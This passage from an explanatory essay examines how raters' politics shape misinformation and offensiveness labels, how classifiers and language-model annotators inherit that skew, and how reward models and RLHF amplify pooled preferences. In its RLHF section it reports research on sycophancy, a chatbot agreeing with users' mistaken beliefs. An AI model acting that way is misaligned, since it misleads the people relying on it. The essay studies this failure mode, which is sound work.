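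Some participants read explicit sentences, such as "Republicans say immigration should be made more difficult", and others read vague ones, such as "Republicans say many immigrants are crossing our borders". The researchers also replaced the party's name with "X" for some randomly chosen participants. They measured political identity as the distance between the participant and the party on a left–right scale from 0 to 10.

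Nearly everyone read the explicit sentences correctly. Across all sentences, ideological distance had practically no effect on accuracy. In the Netherlands, each extra point of distance changed the chance of a correct answer by about 0.2 percentage points, and this effect was only borderline significant.

For the vague sentences, political differences were small, and their direction depended on the country and on the definition of a correct answer. Under a strict definition, only "no stance" was correct, because the sentence proposed nothing. By that standard, Dutch participants far from the party were correct roughly 40% of the time, compared with 30% for those close to it. Under a looser definition that also accepted some inferred positions, Americans far from the party did about five percentage points worse than those close to it. These mixed results don't support a general rule that people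 misread their opponents.

Hiding the party's name did not reduce the influence of ideological distance in either country, but it helped people of all political views avoid reading too much into vague sentences. In an analysis the researchers had not planned, vague wording lowered accuracy by about 45 percentage points when participants saw the party's name and 30 when they didn't. A party label can therefore cause mistakes without causing a gap between the parties.

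This experiment was about political positions, so it is only indirect evidence about misinformation labels. But many posts are just as vague. One rater might read "they're hiding the real crime figures" as an accusation of fraud, and another as a complaint about late publication. They could agree on every fact about the crime figures and still label the post differently.

### Choosing what to check

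In both of those experiments, researchers chose what people would rate, but many platforms let users report whatever they like. Allen and colleagues and Godel and colleagues found that crowds of ordinary people can identify misinformation accurately. Martel (2024) notes this but argues that partisan motives may undermine that accuracy when people choose what to check. Users might report a post because it helps the other side rather than because it is inaccurate.

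Allen, Martel and Rand studied which tweets people chose to fact-check in Birdwatch, Twitter's pilot of what is now Community Notes on X. Participants could pick any tweet, say whether it was misleading, write a short fact-check and rate other people's fact-checks. According to MIT Sloan's *New research highlights how Twitter is working to reduce spread of misinformation* (2022), Democrats were 3 times as likely to check a Republican's tweet as a fellow Democrat's, and Republicans were 1.5 times as likely to check a Democrat's tweet as a fellow Republican's.

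The difference between 3 and 1.5 has more than one possible explanation. Democrats may have been more partisan in choosing targets. Alternatively, both sides may have been equally partisan, while Republican tweets attracted more checks for some other reason, such as containing more errors or reaching more people. If *b* is the shared preference for checking opponents and *r* is the extra attention to Republican tweets, then:

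b × r = 3 and b / r = 1.5, so b = √4.5 ≈ 2.1 and r = √2 ≈ 1.4

On that assumption, each side was about twice as ready to check its opponents' tweets, and Republican tweets attracted about 1.4 times as many checks for other reasons. The flagging rates alone can't show which explanation is right.

Participants were even more partisan when they rated each other's work. Democrats found 83% of fact-checks by fellow Democrats helpful, compared with 43% of those by Republicans. Republicans found 87% of fact-checks by fellow Republicans helpful, compared with 26% of those by Democrats. A team that used these ratings to decide which fact-checks to trust would reach very different decisions depending on the raters' party.

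A person can flag a tweet for political reasons and still be right that it is misleading. Allen, Martel and Rand asked professional fact-checkers to assess 57 tweets that participants had flagged as misleading, and for 86% of the tweets, at least one fact-checker agreed. Rand suggested that the two sides could effectively police each other. The sample was small, though, and agreement from a single fact-checker is a weak standard. Because the check covered only flagged tweets, it also can't show how many misleading tweets nobody flagged. If one party has fewer active participants, more of its opponents' false claims may go unchecked, even if every flag is correct.

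### Agreeing that a claim is false but not on removing it

Raters can also agree on the facts but disagree about what a platform should do. Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023), in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, surveyed 1,120 American Democrats and Republicans in summer 2021. They showed each participant two false political headlines, one favoring each party. They told participants that independent fact-checkers had established that each headline was false, then asked whether the social media company should remove it.

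Some participants believed the false headlines. Democrats rated as accurate 25% of the headlines that suited them and 11% of those that suited Republicans. Republicans rated as accurate 32% of the headlines that suited them and 21% of those that suited Democrats. The partisan bias in belief was similar, at 14 percentage points for Democrats and 11 for Republicans, though Republicans were more likely to believe either kind of headline. Because every headline was false, these figures can't measure how well participants distinguished true headlines from false ones.

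The parties differed far more over removal. The table gives the share of answers for all participants, including those who believed a headline.

| Response to a false headline | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| The company should remove it | 69% | 34% |
| They would report it as harmful | 49% | 27% |
| Removing it would be censorship | 29% | 65% |

To see whether belief explained the gap, Appel and colleagues looked only at answers from people who rated the headline as inaccurate. Among them, Democrats were still about twice as likely as Republicans to want it removed. Because these people might be unusual members of their parties, the researchers also looked at eight headlines that both parties rated as inaccurate to a similar degree, and the gap remained.

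Democrats wanted to remove 75% of the false headlines that suited Republicans but 64% of those that suited Democrats, and part of that difference remained among people who knew the headlines were false. Republicans wanted to remove 34% of both kinds. In both parties, the difference by headline type is much smaller than the gap between the parties, so most of the disagreement seems to come from different views about whether to remove content at all.

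In *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues (2023) asked 2,564 people about posts that denied election results, the Holocaust or climate change, or opposed vaccination. Respondents' own politics affected their answers on all four topics, but the politics of the person who wrote the post made little or no difference.

These results differ from Weerasooriya and colleagues' findings on offensive comments, where Democrats and Republicans wanted to remove similar shares of what they found offensive. For false headlines, labels would depend much more on raters' politics if raters were asked about removal than if they were asked about accuracy. If every rater answered at their party's average rate, a majority of a five-person panel would vote to remove a false headline about 82% of the time on an all-Democratic panel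 and 22% on an all-Republican one. A classifier trained on those votes would learn the panel's views on free speech as well as its judgments of what is false.

The size of the gap may be specific to its time and setting. Appel and colleagues used only headlines that attacked politicians, and participants' survey answers had no effect on anyone's post. They also cite research from about 15 years earlier in which Democrats were the stronger defenders of free speech. If party leaders have shaped these preferences, they could shift again if the leaders change.

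### Why unequal flagging doesn't prove bias

Misinformation labels often fall more heavily on one party's posts. Differences in what people post can cause this even when raters are unbiased, though people on that side may take it as proof of bias. Suppose groups A and B each write 1,000 posts, and 100 of A's and 40 of B's are false. If raters flag 80% of false posts and 5% of true ones in both groups, they will flag 125 posts from group A (80 false and 45 true) and 80 from group B (32 false and 48 true).

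The raters have treated both groups identically, yet they have flagged over 50% more posts from group A. To flag 125 posts from each group while still catching 80% of the false ones, they would have to wrongly flag 93 of group B's true posts instead of 48, so equal totals would be a sign of bias. A proper test compares the share of each group's true posts that raters flagged and the share of its false posts that they missed. This requires an independent way to decide which posts are false.

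In *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) applied this reasoning to Twitter suspensions. They sampled 9,000 people who had posted about the 2020 US election, half of whom had used a pro-Trump hashtag and half a pro-Biden one. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the pro-Trump accounts and 4.5% of the pro-Biden accounts, so the pro-Trump accounts were 4.4 times as likely to be suspended (MIT Sloan, *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*, 2024).

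The researchers compared what the two groups had shared in the month before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers rated the trustworthiness of 60 news sites. Because critics often accuse fact-checkers of leaning left, the researchers also collected ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people. By either set of ratings, the pro-Trump users had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. Slashdot's *Social Media Sanctions Hit Conservatives More, But Due to Content Sharing* reports that the result also held for sites that Republican-only panels considered untrustworthy.

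The Republican-only ratings are the most useful part of this evidence. If left-leaning raters had created the difference by marking down conservative sites, it should have disappeared when only Republicans rated them, but it didn't. Mosleh and colleagues found similar patterns in seven other datasets, covering 16 countries between 2016 and 2023. In Britain and Germany, for example, conservative politicians and other prominent conservatives shared links to lower-quality sites than their liberal counterparts.

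However, similar ratios don't prove that the sharing caused the suspensions. Platforms also suspend people for spam, harassment and other offences, and the researchers accept that Twitter may have been politically biased as well. Rand also points out that politically active Twitter users don't represent Americans in general. The study supports the narrower conclusion that a neutral rule against sharing low-quality news could have produced a large gap in suspensions without any biased ratings.

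### Whose posts receive Community Notes

In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) studied individual posts instead of news sites. They used Community Notes, in which X users propose notes on posts they consider misleading and other users rate the notes. X publishes a note as "helpful" only if people who usually disagree with each other approve of it. The researchers analysed 218,382 English-language notes written between January 2023 and June 2024. They estimated each poster's party mainly from the accounts the poster followed. When two such estimates conflicted or one was missing, they had a language model read the poster's posts.

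| Notes | On Republicans' posts | On Democrats' posts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Rated helpful | 70% | 30% | 2.3 |

Notes on Republicans' posts became "helpful" more often (10.4%) than notes on Democrats' posts (6.8%). The difference remained when the researchers accounted for the topic and the poster's number of followers. If Democrats had been targeting Republicans with weak or purely political notes, raters from both sides should have approved a smaller share of the notes on Republicans' posts. Political targeting did occur. For example, users proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts, and only 13 became "helpful".

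The gap varied by subject. Republicans wrote 82% of the posts with helpful notes about health, or about 4.5 times as many as Democrats, but 64% of those about the economy. The gap also depended somewhat on how the researchers estimated party. When they used only one of their two methods based on social connections, the overall ratio of Republican to Democratic posts fell from 2.3 to 1.7 or 2.1, depending on the method.

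Renault and colleagues also checked whether Republicans simply posted more. In a random sample of 474,394 English posts containing the word "the", Democrats posted more than Republicans, although the gap had narrowed since Elon Musk bought the platform in 2022. But the sample was not limited to posts that made factual claims. If Republicans made more factual claims about health or politics, they could receive more notes even if their claims were no more likely to be false than Democrats' claims.

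The asymmetry is hard to blame on one-sided raters, because a note that pleases only Democrats should not be rated helpful. But the researchers' conclusion that bias among raters can't explain it is a little too strong. Raters judge the note as well as the post, so if people who checked Democrats' posts wrote worse notes on average, fewer of their notes would be rated helpful even when the posts were equally misleading. A false post also can't receive a helpful note unless somebody chooses to write one.

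### Disputes over the measurements

Site ratings are a crude way to measure misinformation. An untrustworthy site can publish an accurate story, and someone can use an accurate story from a respected newspaper to support a false claim. Renault and colleagues add that most posts contain no link. *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter* (Mosleh and Rand, 2022) supplements site ratings with PolitiFact's verdicts on statements by the public figures whom users followed. Users who followed figures with worse records also shared news from lower-quality sites and were more likely to be conservative. This method helps with the objection to site ratings, but it still relies on professional fact-checkers, whom many conservatives distrust.

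The choice of items can also create or hide a political difference. Mosleh and colleagues built their list of 60 sites by taking the 20 with the most traffic in each of three categories: mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake news. Someone had to sort the sites into these categories before any panel rated them. In survey experiments, researchers pick the headlines, and a set with unusually convincing falsehoods from one side will make the other side look more discerning.

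The Australian statements in Draws and colleagues' study show how much the choice of statements can affect the results. American workers overrated statements from the Labor Party by 0.51 on average, but those from the Liberal Party, its conservative rival, by only 0.08. Few of the workers are likely to have had strong loyalties to either party, and the experts' ratings were balanced between the two. The most likely explanation is that some of the statements were easier to believe. The same gap between Democratic and Republican statements would have looked like political bias.

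People also disagree about what counts as misinformation, an objection Reason magazine raised in its commentary on Mosleh and colleagues' paper. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* uses a broad definition that covers selective information and half-truths as well as false statements. It also describes a continuing debate over whether to judge truth by the evidence, by expert opinion or by signs of manipulative technique. These standards can conflict. For example, a post that gives a correct crime statistic without context is factually accurate but might still be judged misleading.

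Asking Republicans to rate the sites partly answers this objection, because it lets the accused side apply its own standard. But people of either party may distrust a site merely because they have never heard of it. The site ratings also don't show how much context a true statement needs before it stops being misleading. Raters who agree on every fact can still disagree about that, so asking them whether a post is "misleading" probably leaves more room for politics than asking whether it is "false".

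## How classifiers take on the politics of their annotators

Developers don't normally give a classifier any information about its annotators' politics. But if the annotators' political identities affected their labels, a classifier that fits those labels well will reproduce the effect, including on texts that no annotator has read.

### From skewed labels to skewed verdicts

During training, the classifier gives each comment a score between 0 and 1. Training penalises scores that are far from the comment's label, which is 1 for offensive and 0 for harmless. The classifier gives about the same score to comments it can't distinguish. If their labels conflict, the total penalty is smallest when that score equals the share that panels labelled offensive. Developers then choose a cut-off, often 0.5, and the system flags every comment that scores above it. With majority-vote labels and a cut-off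 of 0.5, the system therefore tends to flag a comment if most panels would label similar comments offensive.

In the earlier example, 70% of Democrats, 50% of Independents and 30% of Republicans would flag a certain kind of comment. Five-person panels from the Mechanical Turk pilot pool would label about 66% of these comments offensive. A classifier trained on those labels that can't tell the comments apart will score them all at about 0.66 and flag every one. If the two parties' shares of the pool were swapped, it would score them all at about 0.34 and flag none. The share of comments labeled offensive would differ by 32 percentage points between the two pools, but the share flagged by the classifier would differ by 100. Real classifiers can usually detect some differences between similar comments, so the effect will rarely be this large.

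Random mistakes do less damage. Suppose careless work flips 20% of labels, whatever the comment. If panels would otherwise have labelled a share *s* of some kind of comment offensive, the share in the data becomes:

0.8s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.2 + 0.6s

A share of 90% falls to 74% and a share of 30% rises to 38%, but neither crosses 50%. The classifier's scores become less extreme, but its verdicts stay the same.

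This works only with plenty of examples. If the training data contain just five comments of the 30% kind, the chance that most of them are labeled "offensive" rises from 16% to 28%. The mistakes also have to be equally likely in both directions. If most of the options count as hate speech, workers who click at random will push the boundary toward classifying more comments as hate speech.

Political differences between annotators depend on the content, so the same pool will shift the labels for the same kinds of comment in the same direction each time, and these shifts don't cancel out.

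A classifier can also pick up the skew from individual words. If raters mark posts containing a reclaimed slur as racist, the classifier may associate the word with racism and flag friendly messages between Black users. Wich, Bauer and Groh (2020), in *Impact of Politically Biased Data on Hate Speech Classification*, cite earlier findings that widely used hate speech datasets are biased against African American English, partly because posts in the dialect are overrepresented among those labelled abusive.

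### Why the usual test misses the problem

Developers usually test a classifier on labelled comments that they held back from training. If the same pool of annotators labelled both sets, the test labels have the same skew as the training labels. The table shows how often two classifiers, one that flags every comment in the example above and one that flags none, would match the test labels.

| Who labels the test comments | Classifier that flags all | Classifier that flags none |
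|---|---|---|
| Pilot pool | 66% | 34% |
| Pool with equal party shares | 50% | 50% |
| Pilot pool with party shares swapped | 34% | 66% |

A team that used the pilot pool for both jobs would conclude that flagging everything was clearly better, even though the balanced pool's labels give no reason to prefer either classifier.

High agreement among the test raters does not rule out political skew. In Weerasooriya and colleagues' study, for example, Independents and Republicans shared mistaken beliefs about which abortion comments would offend Democrats. To find the skew, a team needs to collect test labels from people outside the original pool and compare results by political group and kind of content.

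### Training on politically skewed data

Wich and colleagues tested the effect of political skew by building it into a dataset. They started with German tweets that earlier researchers had labelled offensive or non-offensive. They kept the offensive tweets and replaced a third, two thirds or all of the non-offensive ones with tweets from a left-wing network, a right-wing network or a politically neutral sample.

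To find the two networks, they chose seven accounts on each side, including politicians, party youth organisations and an extremist group. They then looked for users who had retweeted at least four of the seven, and for other accounts those users often retweeted. They matched the new tweets to the old ones by topic, so that a difference in subject matter wouldn't explain the results.

Wich and colleagues treated all the new tweets as non-offensive without having anyone label them, reasoning that members of a network would have reported anything that broke its norms. In effect, they simulated annotators who accept everything their own side posts. For each network and replacement rate, they built ten datasets and trained a small neural classifier three times on each, holding back a different third of the data for testing each time. They scored each classifier with F1, a measure that falls when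 a classifier misses offensive tweets or flags harmless ones.

Wich and colleagues found that political bias in the data made the classifiers perform worse. This supports the general claim that skewed data can harm a classifier, but their test differs from the usual annotation problem. The researchers varied the texts as well as the standard for judging them, and they used an extreme standard that few real annotators would apply.

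How the researchers tested the classifiers also affects what the lower scores mean. The held-back tweets came from the same altered datasets, so a classifier scored lower if it flagged an abusive tweet from one of the political networks. The most likely reason for the drop is that the data combined two standards. The original annotators had marked some hostile tweets as offensive, while the researchers assumed similar ones were harmless. If a single pool of annotators applied one skewed standard throughout, the labels would not conflict in this way, and a classifier trained on them could score well.

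*Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators' Demographic Characteristics*, by Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh (2020), addresses the annotation problem more directly because it varies the annotators. They trained classifiers on labels from demographically distinct groups and found bias linked to age, education and first language, but couldn't confirm any for gender. Training classifiers separately on Democrats' and Republicans' labels for identical comments would isolate the effect of political identity much better than swapping the tweets does.

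### Whose ratings did Perspective resemble?

Researchers can also test whose judgments a finished classifier's scores resemble. Sap and colleagues did this with Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit that the *New York Times* and other news sites have used to moderate comments. In October 2021, they obtained its scores for the 571 posts in their second study and compared them with ratings from different groups of participants.

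On anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of participants who scored above average on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with the ratings of those who scored below average. The difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). On posts in African American English, the scores were closer to the racism ratings of women and of people with more traditional values.

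Political identity itself made little difference to how closely Perspective's scores matched annotators' ratings. Sap and colleagues made 80 comparisons across ten traits, four kinds of post and two kinds of rating. Twenty passed their loosest significance threshold (p < 0.1), where about eight would be expected to by chance. Only one of the 20 compared liberals with conservatives. On posts with slurs or other vulgar words for groups of people, Perspective's scores were slightly closer to liberals' offensiveness ratings than to conservatives'.

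Sap and colleagues suggest that Perspective underestimates the toxicity of anti-Black posts much as people with racist beliefs do. Their evidence is a correlation, which can't establish this because it compares how people and the system rank posts and doesn't measure how high the scores are. Participants with low racist-beliefs scores may also have rated nearly all the anti-Black posts highly toxic, which would leave less variation for any system to match. The researchers call the comparison a pilot study, and it's too weak to show that Perspective had taken on either side's politics.

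Kumar and colleagues compared Perspective's scores with the judgments of their much larger group of raters. On comments that Perspective rated 90% likely to be toxic, only half of the participants agreed. The score is supposed to describe how likely an audience is to see a comment as toxic, so closer to 90% should have agreed.

Majority voting can produce part of such a gap. If 75% of people would flag a comment, a five-person panel will label it toxic about 90% of the time. A classifier that learned perfectly from those labels would score the comment 0.9, even though a quarter of people disagreed. If Perspective had learned from such votes, that would explain agreement falling to 75%, but not to 50%. The rest of the gap could come from differences in the comments, the instructions or the raters. Agreement was higher in a small pilot for the same study, where raters judged comments scoring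 above 0.9 to be toxic overall and agreed 80% of the time.

Instagram's classifier had the opposite problem. It flagged only 27% of the comments that most of Kumar and colleagues' participants considered toxic.

Liberals and conservatives in this study were about equally likely to call a comment toxic overall, so neither result is direct evidence of political skew. Much of the mismatch seems to have come from differences between individuals. Adjusting Perspective's cut-off for each demographic group improved accuracy by 22%, compared with 86% when the researchers adjusted it for each person.

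### Nine classifiers, nine standards

Weerasooriya and colleagues compared classifiers with each other, which let them study millions of comments without paying anyone to label them. They trained eight classifiers on well-known datasets and added Detoxify, a public model trained on data from Jigsaw. They ran all nine on three million YouTube comments, a million each from the channels of CNN, Fox News and MSNBC.

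The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. It was 0.27 for CNN, 0.25 for Fox News and 0.22 for MSNBC. On nine other collections, including Reddit posts and comments on BBC videos, it ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. The nine classifiers unanimously flagged only 0.03% of the YouTube comments. About 17.5% of comments were flagged by exactly one classifier, so whether a platform flagged them would depend on which classifier it used.

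The researchers trained eight of the classifiers themselves, using the same language model, BERT, and the same settings, so the disagreement among those eight must come mostly from their training data. Annotators' politics is only one possible cause. The datasets also came from different platforms, used different definitions, and ranged from 9% to 83% offensive examples. A classifier trained on the 83% dataset will tend to flag far more than one trained on the 9% dataset.

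Weerasooriya and colleagues compared the majority vote of the nine classifiers with each political group's majority verdict to see which party the classifiers resembled. The table gives Cohen's kappa for each comparison.

| Classifiers compared with | General comments | Abortion | Guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Democrats | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Independents | 0.17 | 0.02 | −0.02 |

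The classifiers' outputs were slightly closer to Republicans' judgments on general comments and slightly closer to Democrats' on abortion and guns. These differences are too small to show a partisan leaning in the classifiers, especially since some of the groups' judgments come from only six people.

The classifiers' low agreement with every group is more informative. A third of the general comments had split the classifiers almost evenly, which would lower agreement with anyone, but that doesn't fully explain the result. If the classifiers had matched people perfectly on the other two thirds and done no better than a coin toss on that third, kappa would still have been about 0.67, assuming about half of all the comments were offensive.

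Much of the mismatch probably came from the classifiers' reliance on swear words. The classifiers missed a dismissive comment about Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender former Olympic champion, that all three political groups found offensive. They also missed some swear words that users had disguised by misspelling them. Republicans were somewhat more likely than Democrats to object to swearing, so the labels from a classifier that relied on swear words could match Republicans' labels slightly better than Democrats', even if the classifier had learned nothing about politics.

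These results come from the 2021 version of Perspective and from classifiers built on BERT, both of which belong to an earlier generation of moderation tools. The results help explain how labels shape a classifier, but they can't show which party today's moderation models resemble.

### Language models as annotators

Teams increasingly use large language models to label data, which seems to offer a way to avoid the influence of human annotators' politics. In an early test, Weerasooriya and colleagues told GPT-3.5 that it was a registered Democrat, Republican or Independent and asked how offensive a comment would be to someone from another group. Its answers agreed more with the majority vote of the nine classifiers than with people's judgments.

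In *PARTISANLENS*, Maggini, Piot and colleagues (2026) tried more detailed personas. Nine people, three for each language, labelled 1,617 Spanish, Italian and Portuguese news headlines about immigration. They judged whether each headline was hyperpartisan, meaning one-sided or ideologically extreme, and whether it promoted the conspiracy theory that elites are deliberately replacing native populations with migrants. They also recorded its stance on immigration.

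Each annotator took two political quizzes. The researchers turned each person's results into a short profile that also included details such as age, gender and religion. They gave each profile to a language model and compared the model's labels with those of the person it was imitating. The table shows average Cohen's kappa for GPT-5-mini, a small model from OpenAI, with and without the profiles.

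| Headlines and label | People with each other | Model without profile | Model with profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, hyperpartisan | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Spanish, conspiracy | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Spanish, stance | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Italian, hyperpartisan | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Italian, conspiracy | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Italian, stance | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Portuguese, hyperpartisan | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
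| Portuguese, conspiracy | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Portuguese, stance | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

The profiles clearly helped with conspiracy labels in Spanish and Italian. Elsewhere they made little difference, and the model always agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. The Portuguese conspiracy figures mean little because only nine headlines received that label. Maggini and colleagues also tested Meta's Llama, but compared a version with profiles against a different version that had extra training, so the training could explain any difference.

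Even the improvements may have little to do with politics. The profiles mixed political views with other traits, so either could have helped. If a profile's politics mattered, the model should have matched the imitated annotator more closely than the others. Maggini and colleagues planned that comparison but report only how well the model matched the imitated annotator. Their annotators also agreed so often, particularly in Spanish, that there was little political disagreement to imitate.

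Some of the model's errors were simple misreadings. In Portuguese, for example, *Imigrantes* can mean "immigrants" or refer to a Brazilian highway, and the model had difficulty distinguishing the two in headlines.

Even without a persona, a language model can apply a different political standard from the one people use. In *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, Chatterjee (2026) compared how models and people decide whether a news article is left, centre or right. The human labels for the 9,830 articles came from in-house experts at AllSides, a company that rates the political lean of news. Chatterjee estimated how much an article's tone towards a topic, such as Donald Trump or the Democratic Party, affected the label.

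On the most partisan topics, tone moved all the annotators' labels in the same direction. A warmer tone towards Trump, for example, moved labels to the right, and a warmer tone towards Barack Obama moved them to the left. But tone affected the labels of models without extra training two to three times as much as it affected the experts' labels. On a scale where left is 0, centre is 1 and right is 2, an increase of one standard deviation in warmth towards Trump moved the experts' labels by 0.043 and those of Llama 3.3 70B by 0.106. For a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini further trained on the experts' labels, the shift was 0.045.

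A standard accuracy test wouldn't have revealed this. Before the extra training, Llama gave tone more weight than GPT-4o-mini did, yet it had a higher F1 score (55 compared with 50).

Chatterjee attributes the difference to assumptions the models acquired in training, but there are other possible explanations. The experts may have known which outlet published an article and so relied less on its tone, whereas the models received only the text. Llama also produced the tone measurements. If it misread an article as friendly to Trump, it may have made the same mistake when labelling the article's ideology, which would exaggerate the connection between tone and ideology labels. Such repeated mistakes can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o-mini also overweighted tone before its extra training.

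The experts' labels aren't neutral either. Shen and Rosé (2021) asked people to label the ideology of American political discussions on Reddit, and found evidence that annotators' political affiliation and exposure to political news may affect how consistently they judge it.

Replacing people with a language model therefore moves the political influence to the model's training. A team that uses the model without further training gets whatever associations between words and politics it learned earlier, partly from people's writing and stated preferences. Training it further on human labels, as Chatterjee did, moves its judgments closer to those of the people who wrote the labels. The model can also affect which items people label. Maggini and colleagues used a small version of Llama to sort about 400,000 headlines, then used the results to choose the 1,617 that people would judge.

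Labeling a whole dataset with one model is like giving every comment to the same annotator. Annotators on a human panel differ in their politics, so some of their leanings cancel out, but repeated runs of one model will mostly repeat the same lean. But a model is much easier to test than a workforce, because a team can swap the party names in thousands of comments, run the model again and count how many labels change.

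## How a reward model combines the preferences of opposed groups

When liberals and conservatives prefer different answers, a reward model's scores depend on how many raters came from each group and how consistently each group chose one answer over the other.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning comparisons into scores. It assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the gap between their scores, r₁ and r₂:

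P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. A gap of 1 point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% probability, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change these probabilities. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025), a study of whose opinions released reward models favour, likewise notes that training a chatbot depends on how the answers rank against each other, not on their absolute scores.

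To see what the model learns from a mixed pool, let *p* be the share of all comparisons that favour answer 1, *d* the score gap r₁ − r₂, and *q* the probability that the formula gives for that gap. Training looks for the gap that makes the raters' choices most likely, which means minimising this loss:

loss = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

The slope of the loss as *d* changes is q − p. While *q* is below *p*, widening the gap lowers the loss, and once *q* is above *p*, narrowing it does. The loss is therefore smallest when *q* equals *p*. Solving the Bradley–Terry formula for the gap then gives:

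d = log(p / (1 − p))

The gap is the log-odds of the pooled preference share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use the same equation in their work on stressed raters.

Suppose that, for the two earlier answers about voter ID laws, group A prefers answer 1 in 80% of comparisons and group B prefers it in 30%. If 70% of raters come from group A, the pooled share is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65, and the gap is log(0.65 / 0.35), or 0.62. The table gives the gap for other pools.

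| Raters from group A | Pooled share preferring answer 1 | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 70% | 65% | 0.62 |
| 50% | 55% | 0.20 |
| 40% | 50% | 0 |
| 30% | 45% | −0.20 |
| 0% | 30% | −0.85 |

With 30% of raters from group A, the gap changes sign and answer 2 scores higher. Neither group has changed its mind about anything.

The two scores also don't show whether annotators are in a political dispute or nearly indifferent. An evenly split pool gives a gap of 0.20, but a pool in which everyone had the same slight preference for answer 1, choosing it 55% of the time, would give the same gap.

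### How training enlarges the gap

In the last stage of RLHF, the penalty for drifting from the earlier version of the chatbot uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the chatbot's probabilities have moved from where they started. Its weight, λ, sets how strongly it holds the chatbot back. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal trade-off between a high score and a small penalty. For two answers, it comes to:

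new odds = starting odds × e^(d / λ)

If the chatbot was equally likely to give either answer at the start and λ is 0.1, a gap of 0.62 produces odds of about 490 to 1 for answer 1, and a gap of 0.20 produces odds of about 7 to 1. The effect is large because *d* is a log-odds, so dividing it by 0.1 raises the raters' odds to the tenth power. The next table shows how often the trained chatbot would give answer 1.

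| Raters from group A | Raters' choices | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 65% | 65% | 78% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 30% | 45% | 45% | 40% | 12% |

When the penalty weight λ is 1, the chatbot gives each answer as often as raters chose it. With a weaker penalty, it gives the more popular answer far more often than raters chose it. With no penalty, it would give only the higher-scoring answer, so the raters who preferred the other one could have no influence on what it writes, even if they were a third or nearly half of the total.

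Small changes in the pool matter most when opinion is evenly divided. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example, the pooled share moves from 50% to 53%, which creates a gap of 0.12. In the voter ID example, raising group A's share of the raters from 40% to 46% would produce the same change. With λ at 0.1, the chatbot would then give answer 1 77% of the time, up from 50%.

Some developers use the reward model in another way, called best-of-N, in which the chatbot writes several answers and the system shows the user the highest-scoring one. Suppose it writes eight, each equally likely to be answer 1 or answer 2. If answer 1 scores higher by any margin, the user sees it unless all eight are answer 2, so it appears 99.6% of the time. A pool with 41% of its raters from group A would therefore produce almost the same chatbot as a pool drawn entirely from group A.

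Shapira and colleagues study sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs, but their result applies to any trait that is more common among high-scoring answers. In their experiments, such reward gaps were common and changed the chatbot's behaviour in every configuration. They show that the change is small if the original chatbot almost always or almost never showed the trait. For example, an answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000 rises only to about 7 in 1,000 when its odds increase sevenfold.

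### What the calculation assumes

The figures of 490 to 1 and 7 to 1 describe an ideal case in which the reward model fits the pooled share for this pair exactly. In practice, only a few people may compare any given pair, so the model has to estimate the share from similar pairs, and it may blend questions on which the groups divide differently. The figures also assume that training continues until it reaches the best possible trade-off, though engineers often stop well before that, and that nothing in the prompt reveals the user's politics. If prompts do reveal the user's politics, one chatbot can learn to give each side the answer that side prefers.

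This also assumes that there are only two answers. With more, each answer's score depends on how it does against all the others. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that Bradley–Terry training on a mixed group of raters then ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) defines an answer's Borda count as the sum of the shares of raters who prefer it to each of the other answers.

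Under this rule, an answer that most raters rank first can lose. Suppose answer 1 concludes that voter ID laws burden Black voters more than other voters, answer 2 sets out both sides, and answer 3 does too but is badly written. Sixty percent of raters rank answer 1 first, then 2, then 3. The other 40% rank answer 2 first, then 3, then 1.

| Answer | Preferred to answer 1 | Preferred to answer 2 | Preferred to answer 3 | Borda count |
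|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| 2 | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 |

If raters had compared only the first two answers, answer 1 would have scored 0.41 higher than answer 2. When the badly written answer is included and every pair is compared equally often, answer 2 scores about 0.30 higher than answer 1, although 60% of raters still prefer answer 1 to answer 2. The choice of which drafts to show raters can therefore determine which political answer scores higher, even if nobody intended it to.

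### Why a balanced pool isn't neutral

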